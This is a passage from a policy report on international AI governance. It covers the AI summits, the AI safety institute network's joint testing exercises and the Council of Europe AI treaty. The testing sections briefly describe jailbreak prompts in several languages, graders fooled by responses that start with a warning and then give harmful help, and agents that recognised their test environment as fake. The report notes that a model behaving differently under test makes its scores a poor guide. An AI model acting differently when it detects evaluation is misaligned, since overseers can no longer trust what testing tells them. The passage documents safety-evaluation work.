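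| **Rights** | Human rights, fairness, privacy and data protection | Human rights, democratic values and privacy | Human rights, with AI that is "inclusive" and "ethical" | Not mentioned |
| **Access** | A secondary aim: closing the digital divide | One of three goals, under the name of inclusivity | The first priority listed | The main subject |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "rights". The Bletchley text uses "risk" more than a dozen times. Safety gradually lost its central place over the course of the summits, but rights were still present in the Paris text.

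Company commitments changed in the same direction. In New Delhi, AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on testing the models in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the second promise, which leaves participants "flexibility" in their methods. Such tests are useful to someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice in Tamil, but neither promise deals with dangerous capabilities or follows up on the thresholds from Seoul.

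### Why Washington and Beijing both endorsed the New Delhi text

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, sounded as if he would refuse again. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He approved of the change from "safety" to "action" and "impact" in the summits' names, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He also advised governments not to join efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed their self-determination.

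The United States could endorse the declaration anyway because it requires almost nothing of signatories. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and governments merely "take note" of most of the initiatives it lists, such as a charter on access to AI resources. It also refers to "national sovereignty", "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", all of which fit Kratsios's speech. The endorsement might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, as Brookings suggests, but a government can sign a text like this without changing its policy.

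The administration also wanted to sell American AI abroad. According to the White House, Kratsios brought Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, and William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. Kratsios announced new finance for countries that buy American AI, a scheme to include those countries' companies in the export packages, and a technology branch of the Peace Corps to help with installation. An Indian declaration about affordable access to AI helped this sales effort, and refusing to sign it would have offended India, which was both the host and a large potential customer.

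India seems to have settled the wording well before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, already contains the passages on sovereignty and voluntary measures. The final declaration came out on 21 February, a day later than expected, but is almost identical to the draft.

China's reasons are harder to establish. It had signed at Bletchley Park and in Paris, so endorsing the Indian text was in line with its usual practice. The declaration also avoided several difficulties for China, since the text does not mention human rights or require Chinese companies to publish anything. It encourages open-source AI and wider access for developing countries, which suits China because its developers release many of their models openly and want users abroad.

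Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, Cuba and the United States all endorsed the declaration. Such broad support is impressive, but it also shows how little the declaration required.

### Counting the endorsers

Press reports give several totals for New Delhi because governments kept joining after the announcement.

- On 21 February there were 88 endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, which were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
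- By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That made 91, or 89 countries and the two organisations. An intermediate list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, with Bangladesh but without the other two.
- The foreign ministry's list now also includes Colombia, for a total of 92.

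The "91 nations" in headlines such as Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) therefore include two organisations.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting product of the summits is a scientific report. Governments at Bletchley Park backed it as a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it was meant to bring together and summarize the latest research to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to advise Bengio's writing team. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition was published in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

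Britain released the latest edition in February 2026, and Bengio presented it in New Delhi. It covers the abilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, including agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Brookings found it notably concrete about testing and safeguards, and clear about the gaps in the evidence. The report discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The Seoul thresholds work the same way. The report also describes existing benchmarks as immature, which weakens any such promise because a developer cannot reliably tell that a model has crossed a threshold if the test for it is poor.

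The report has continued through a change of government in Britain and two summits that were mainly about other topics. It gives ministries without their own AI experts a common source, though they have to decide for themselves how to respond to its findings. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report, and the UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

### Did the summits lose their purpose?

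Many observers of the Paris summit thought the series was moving away from safety. An NPR report by Shivaram (2025) described it as "becoming less and less about safety", and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the enthusiasm there for AI's benefits cast doubt on the future of the Seoul commitments. A year later, Brookings called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Fortune (2026) found it "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped it would help middle powers shape AI.

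Others preferred the wider agenda. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the safety framing but were disappointed with the result. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that it is good for the world to see AI as more than a race between the United States and China. The lists of endorsers support this view. Three African and two Latin American countries signed at Bletchley Park, compared with 12 from Africa and 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean in New Delhi. Many of these governments have no frontier developer to regulate and are more immediately worried that their citizens will not be able to afford AI or use it in their own languages.

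Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so later hosts did not have to drop such warnings to attract developing countries. The declaration's list of signatories was short largely because Britain invited few governments. Among the major powers, the United States changed its position most between 2023 and 2026. Biden's officials accepted a text about catastrophic risk in 2023. Trump's officials refused a milder one in Paris, then accepted one in New Delhi that did not mention risk. India had its own reasons for concentrating on access, but the United States would probably not have endorsed a declaration with a stronger passage on safety.

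Brookings argues that safety has survived as practical work on testing and standards. That is true of the International AI Safety Report and of the government safety institutes that Britain and others founded around the summits. This work can continue even if summit declarations don't mention it. Follow-up on company promises suffered most. The Seoul commitments had a deadline because another summit was coming, and companies knew that ministers could ask about their frameworks there. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration names the companies that failed to publish a framework or sets them a new deadline.

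Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Because it endorsed both the Bletchley Park and New Delhi texts, it could put access and severe risks on the same agenda without contradicting itself. It could also ask the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments to bring their current frameworks and a record of every change. This would need no new agreement because the companies have already promised both.

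## The network of government AI safety institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models. Without it, they would have had to rely on the developers' own tests. An institute's staff give a model tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer system, and score the results. They also vary the instructions and tools, because a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with a better one.

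The British and US governments created their AI safety institutes without new legislation. Rishi Sunak's government built the British institute out of a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023, and the US Commerce Department put the American one inside NIST. This was quick, but it let later governments rename, redirect or close either institute without a legislative vote.

### From two institutes to ten members

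The US and UK institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began testing models together, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They were able to test a version of the model before its release only because OpenAI let them. Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart have since jointly tested whether AI agents leak data.

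The wider network grew out of a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy signed the statement, but that the American secretaries of state and commerce later announced Kenya as the final founding member instead. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

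In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) aimed to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. The United States became the network's chair. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and fake sexual images. USAID promised the largest share, $3.8 million, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025.

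### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They used public benchmarks that they knew were too easy, because they wanted to compare their methods and not to learn anything new about the model. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

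| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths was a technical error. The three teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Their software also extracted the final answer in different ways. A model that solves a problem can still score zero if it reaches the length limit before answering or puts the answer where the software doesn't search for it.

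Three teams gave the same model a reading test that included questions with no answer, and scored it by F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missing and superfluous words. Their scores differed because they prompted the model differently, not because any team made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The American score is closer to what the model can do when someone tries hard, and the British score to what a casual user would get. If the danger threshold were 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British one. Governments that want shared thresholds, as ministers promised in Seoul, have to decide which of these two kinds of performance they mean.

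### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network published on 10 February 2025. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests, a third model graded the responses, and native speakers at the institutes checked the grades.

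*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speakers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Most results come from a single run with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

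The automated grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. Local law also mattered. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

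In a separate strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, and the United States helped with the analysis. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this time the members agreed on prompts beforehand, so they did not have to reconcile their results later.

### Agents, without the Americans

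The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest, and the United States was the only member that did not take part. Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks by AI agents, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on scams such as phishing and impersonation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools.

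Some agents noticed that the tools were fake. One invented an identity, filled in an application for a US social security number, and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to what it will do for a real fraudster.

Automated graders did worse than before. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two graders the institutes tried disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks.

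Britain led the cybersecurity strand, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They ran two models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process or produce from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) led to almost no additional successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, affected one model but hardly affected the other.

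The institutes' online summary names Model F as the model that declined, but the analysis in the full report shows a decline for Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest a cause: Model F, unlike Model E, had extra settings that excluded unlikely words. Two institutes can therefore report the same temperature but run a model under different conditions. Faulty test environments added to the uncertainty, affecting 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed.

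### New names and what changed behind them

Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks, such as AI helping people with weapons and cyberattacks. It had already been testing for these risks, so its main work continued. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists testing the most advanced systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

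The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks, assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome, serve national competition more than shared safety.

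By November 2026 the U.S. centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following the administration's new term for AI. An Associated Press story that month, in the version on ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

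The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The change is partly in wording, because all ten members stayed and still work on testing methods. But in 2024 they also agreed on a research agenda for AI-generated content and on principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI, while their two joint guidance texts of 2026 are about how to measure what a model can do.

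UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, for example that evaluators should state their aims and let others repeat their tests. It also lists five open questions. One is whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm, though a network for AI safety would normally assume that it should.

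### Who coordinates, who pays and who gets access

Britain now coordinates the network. None of its announcements mentions a common budget, so each government presumably pays for its own institute's work.

Membership in the network does not give an institute the right to test anyone's model. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can download. To test an unreleased model, each institute needs the developer's permission. Another government can block access even when the developer is willing, as the American ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models showed in June 2026.

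Members also have unequal roles in the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and since Canada is a rich country, a lack of money cannot fully explain this. Kenya's fraud tasks ran on Singapore's platform, and reviewers scored them under Singapore's rules. In the third exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member, and Kenya, the member where Kiswahili is spoken, had little control over the graders. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test.

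The network is not known to have held a joint exercise after July 2025, but it has published guidance. Britain had promised that a detailed document on good practice would follow in 2026, and the members completed it that July at their meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this document and papers by Singapore on testing whole systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on priorities when resources are short.

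The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies some lessons from the joint tests. It recommends that evaluators record every change to their prompts, use the same scoring rules for every model, and check a sample of automated grades against human judgement. But the guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out the tests most likely to reveal whether a model is dangerous: red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. The network plans to cover agents next and may cover the others later.

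### Does technical work outlast declarations?

Brookings argues that safety has survived as practical work on testing, which implies that technical cooperation withstands political change better than declarations do. The two can be compared directly in February 2025, when the network published its second exercise, with an American contribution, on the day the Paris summit opened. A day later, the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. However, Trump had been in office for only three weeks, so much of the American work probably dated from Biden's presidency. By July, the Americans were absent from the joint tests as well.

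The United States remained in the network. On the American side, NIST announced the points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the July 2026 guidance builds largely on a NIST draft. Even in the exercise the United States missed, testers used the American centre's code for one of the two sets of hacking tasks. The British institute has worked under three prime ministers and wrote to the latest on 29 November 2026 (UK AISI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

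The claim is right about methods, because code and testing guidance remain useful whoever is in office. It is much weaker for joint testing, which needs staff, money and a minister's approval every time. The network also lasted partly by dropping subjects on which its members' governments might disagree. The network still has some standing, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognises its role in making evaluations comparable.

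Critics object that institutes without legal powers depend on the goodwill of companies and ministers. Narayan told Parliament that Britain cannot rely solely on developers to assess their own models, yet his institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. An institute that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model. No law requires the American centre to publish, and it has been silent since its staff came under closer White House attention, though the silence may have other causes. The EU's AI Office, also a member of the network, is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers.

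One advantage of voluntary access is that engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish their employer. It also lets a small institute work across borders. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the British body with keeping the country in touch with both the United States and China, but describes its path as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

In October 2026, the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, British testers will no longer need an invitation, although a developer with no staff or assets in Britain could still refuse them access.

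## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

Governments have written one treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the AI treaty, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, so it does not yet bind anyone.

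### Who negotiated it

The Council of Europe's ministers set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and finished the text in March 2024. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), eleven non-member states took part: the United States, Canada, five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. China, India and Russia did not take part.

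Only Council of Europe member states could vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with people involved, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission slowed the work until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because it did not want a treaty that conflicted with the draft AI Act. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, the United States asked for drafting sessions open only to governments, so that no country's position would become public. The 68 observers from civil society, universities and industry could attend only the plenary meetings.

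Governments' negotiating positions are still secret. When the legal scholar Stoyanova asked for the negotiating records, the secretariat replied that these positions were not public (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Accounts of what each government wanted therefore rely on leaks and anonymous interviews.

### How it differs from an EU law

The treaty shares some ideas with the EU's AI Act, and after the first signatures Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. However, the two work differently. The AI Act, which is modelled on product safety law, applies directly to companies and public bodies in all 27 EU countries, sorts AI systems into risk categories and provides for fines.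 The treaty binds only states and has neither risk categories nor fines. Each state must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government that considers its existing laws good enough can keep them. The drafters intended to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

Earlier drafts of the treaty were stronger. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that the first ones covered both public and private bodies and gave people specific rights, including human review and access to relevant records. The negotiators removed these rights in July 2023. The final text instead requires states to take measures, which leaves more to each government's discretion.

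### What the articles require

The table follows the text published by the Council of Europe (2024). The treaty uses the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, with one small change, to set its scope.

| Articles | What a state must do | How much room it has |
|---|---|---|
| 3: scope | Apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them, and "address" risks from other companies | It chooses how to deal with other companies. National security, defence and most research before release are exempt |
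| 4–5: general duties | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect courts, elections and public debate | For democracy, its measures need only "seek to" provide protection |
| 6–13: principles | Put into practice dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation | It does so in a way "appropriate to its domestic legal system" |
| 14–15: remedies | Give people enough information to contest decisions, a way to complain and procedural safeguards | It decides when an effect on rights is "significant" enough |
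| 16: risk assessment | Have measures to identify, reduce, monitor and document risks, and consider whether to ban some uses | Testing before first use applies only "where appropriate" |
| 23–24: follow-up | Report to a conference of the parties within two years, then "periodically" | The parties decide the format of the reports |
| 26: oversight | Give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to check compliance | The bodies may be part of the government |

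The treaty's principles are about as general as the OECD's. Articles 14, 16 and 26 go further because they require a complaints procedure, a system for assessing risks and an oversight body, and an outsider can check whether a country has them.

The treaty's conference of the parties has no fixed schedule. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary" or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. The parties must agree on its rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They can discuss each other's reports and make recommendations, but the treaty provides no inspectors, court or penalties. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

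### A stopped benefit

Suppose a city uses an AI system to flag people who may no longer qualify for housing benefit. The system flags a woman's claim, a caseworker agrees, and the city stops her payments by letter. If her country were a party and the treaty were in force, it would apply as follows:

1. The city is a public authority, so Article 3 covers the system, even if a private contractor runs it.
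2. Under Article 16, the country must have rules for assessing the system's risks and documenting them. Those rules might require the city to test whether the system wrongly flags some groups more often.
3. Article 14 applies if the system can "significantly affect human rights". Losing the money for rent seems to meet this condition, but the explanatory report leaves the judgement to each state.
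4. The city must then document how it uses the system and give the information to the authorised oversight bodies. The woman gets it "where appropriate and applicable".
5. The information must be sufficient for her to contest the decision if the system made it or "substantially informed" it. The city could argue that the caseworker decided independently and the flag was only a prompt. Each state defines the phrase for itself.
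6. She must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 also requires effective safeguards, and the explanatory report mentions human review as an example.

Article 15 also has a rule on telling people they are dealing with AI, but it covers people who interact with a system, such as a chatbot. This woman only received a letter, so she might not know there was anything to contest.

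A person cannot bring a case under the AI treaty before an international court. They would have to use their country's courts and, if they lived in a Council of Europe state, could eventually go to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova notes that this court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the Convention, so the AI treaty could indirectly help that person's case.

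### The choice on private companies

The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and companies acting for them, unless a government opted in to cover other companies. Euractiv's *From EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) lists Britain, Canada and Israel as supporters of this narrower scope. The EU wanted to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The talks stalled in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

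American domestic politics explains much of this position. Congress had not passed a general law on AI companies, and Joe Biden's executive order mostly covered federal agencies. His negotiators could accept duties that resembled existing policy, but they did not want to promise to regulate the private sector before Congress had acted. The limits of the president's powers therefore helped set the treaty's scope.

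Under the compromise in Article 3, every state must address the risks from private companies but can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Hoxtell regards the compromise as a victory for the American side. The text is somewhat stronger than a pure opt-in, because a state that chooses other measures still has a binding duty to address the risks. But the explanatory report allows voluntary measures, so a government might satisfy the duty with promises like those companies made to the White House in 2023.

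By October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would handle private companies under the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. If a private insurer used AI to stop the woman's sickness payments, Norway would have to give her the protections of Articles 14 and 15, while Ukraine could choose a different approach. A government can change its declaration at any time by notifying the Council of Europe.

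ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs* reproduces an open letter in which civil society groups asked for the treaty to treat public and private bodies equally. Their best argument was that companies design and use most of the systems that threaten people's rights. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly largely agreed. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private companies when they ratify it. Negotiators who accepted the compromise hoped that it would lead more countries to join.

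### The exclusion of national security

On national security, the two sides' positions were reversed. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join while exempting their security services. EU governments, which regarded national security as a national responsibility, gave the Commission no mandate to include it, and the United States gave way.

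The treaty already gives its parties another way to keep China out, because a state that did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the consent of every existing party. Covering national security would have mattered more for how the democracies that joined behave.

Under Article 3, states need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty. Ordinary police work is covered, so the treaty would apply to face-matching software in a burglary investigation but not necessarily to the same software in a search for foreign spies. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had proposed allowing national security restrictions only where the activities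 comply with human rights law. The final text mentions that law but gives the conference no means of enforcing it, and no treaty body can overrule a government that uses the national security label too freely.

### One ratification out of five

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed this position on 23 October 2026:

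| | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 15: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | 5: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Ratification by the EU counts towards the five but not the three. Once these conditions are met, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If they were met on 15 December 2026, for example, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

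The delay also keeps out countries that did not help negotiate the treaty, because they cannot join until it is in force. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana, South Korea and others were interested in observing the committee's work. Interest is mixed among the countries that did help negotiate. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that five Latin American countries took part in the drafting but none had signed by July 2025. Uruguay signed that September, while Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru still have not.

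### The American signature

The Biden administration signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. The signature does not oblige the United States to carry out the treaty. Under general international law, a signatory need only avoid defeating a treaty's purpose, and only until it makes clear that it will not join. Unless the United States ratifies the treaty, it will not have to report to the conference of the parties or have a vote there, and the treaty will provide no remedy to an American who loses a benefit.

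Donald Trump's administration had not withdrawn the US signature by October 2026, but Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely. Leaving the signature in place places no burden on the administration. If it ratified, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, but it would still have to accept duties on federal agencies and report to an international conference, which fits poorly with its rejection of global AI governance.

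All five governments that had threatened to stay out of the treaty eventually signed it. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris summit statement. None of the five has ratified the treaty yet, although the other negotiators accepted a weaker text to get them to join.

### The AI Act as a means of carrying out the treaty

The EU ratified the treaty at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Commission (2025) had proposed to implement it through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so ratification required no new EU law on AI.

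The Act is more precise about the benefits case. Systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits are classified as high-risk, and their developers have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A public authority has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and the Act provides for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. These rules would carry out much of Articles 14 to 16 of the treaty.

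The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July, about ten weeks after the EU ratified the treaty. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) lists the new dates.

The postponement does not currently breach the treaty, because the treaty is not in force. But if the fifth ratification comes before September 2027, the treaty will bind the EU before the high-risk duties for benefits systems apply. The EU could then point to national courts, its data protection law and its ban on certain uses of AI, since the treaty lets parties rely on existing measures. The special rules in data protection law for decisions made solely by automated means may not help the woman in the example,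 because a caseworker made the final decision. The treaty sets no date by which a party must have rules specifically for AI, so it gave EU lawmakers little reason to keep to their original timetable.

### Binding or non-binding?

Supporters of binding agreements argue that treaties last longer than political commitments, give people remedies and show other countries that a promise is serious.

The treaty is modestly more durable than a summit declaration. A government can leave on three months' notice, but it must give that notice formally, which is not required to drop a summit declaration. States also cannot exempt themselves from individual articles when they join, apart from a limited reservation for federal states. However, a future Norwegian government could remain a party and switch to softer measures for companies by amending its declaration under the treaty.

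The better argument for the treaty concerns remedies. Under the OECD principles, people should be able to challenge harmful outcomes, but the principles do not legally require states to provide a complaints body. The treaty creates that duty, with many qualifications, and domestic judges could use it when they interpret national law. A voluntary code for companies gives a benefits claimant no comparable remedy.

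Ratification, which often needs a legislature's vote, also makes a promise more credible. Twenty states have shown support for the treaty but have not yet accepted its duties by ratifying it. A summit declaration does not reveal this difference, because every government that endorses it has done the same thing.

The case for non-binding texts is that governments can agree on them quickly, bring in more countries and revise them as they learn. The G7 wrote its code in five months, whereas the Council of Europe began work in 2019 and its treaty is still not in force. The treaty's signatories cover 47 countries, including the EU's 27 members, while 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But that declaration required almost nothing, so the number of endorsements is a poor measure of what governments will do.

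The drafters tried to give a binding treaty some of the flexibility of soft law. Stoyanova cites a 2020 feasibility study that favored a framework of broad principles because detailed duties might be premature, discourage states from joining and obstruct innovation. General wording can accommodate new technology, but it also allows governments to do little if they wish. The treaty is hard to amend because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

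The treaty is a poor test of whether binding limits on frontier AI could work. It exempts defence and most research before release, and it has no inspections that could reassure a rival. Its main duties concern how a state treats people in its own territory, an area in which it has little to fear from rivals. A binding agreement would help most where each country fears that others will cheat, and the negotiators did not address that problem.

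In November 2024 the Council of Europe's negotiating committee published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee developed it with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The Council of Europe has tested the method with members and observers, and in June 2025 it held a training session for about 100 participants from 30 countries. Any government can use HUDERIA without signing the treaty. A city could use it now to assess its benefits system, but a claimant could not use the treaty to force the city to do so.

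## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have an equal vote, created two bodies on AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports on the evidence, and a Global Dialogue, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society once a year. Neither body can make binding decisions. The Security Council has that power, but it took no decision when it held a briefing on the dangers of advanced AI in September 2026.

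### From two resolutions to two bodies

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The Biden administration drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Assembly promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development and called on member states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law.

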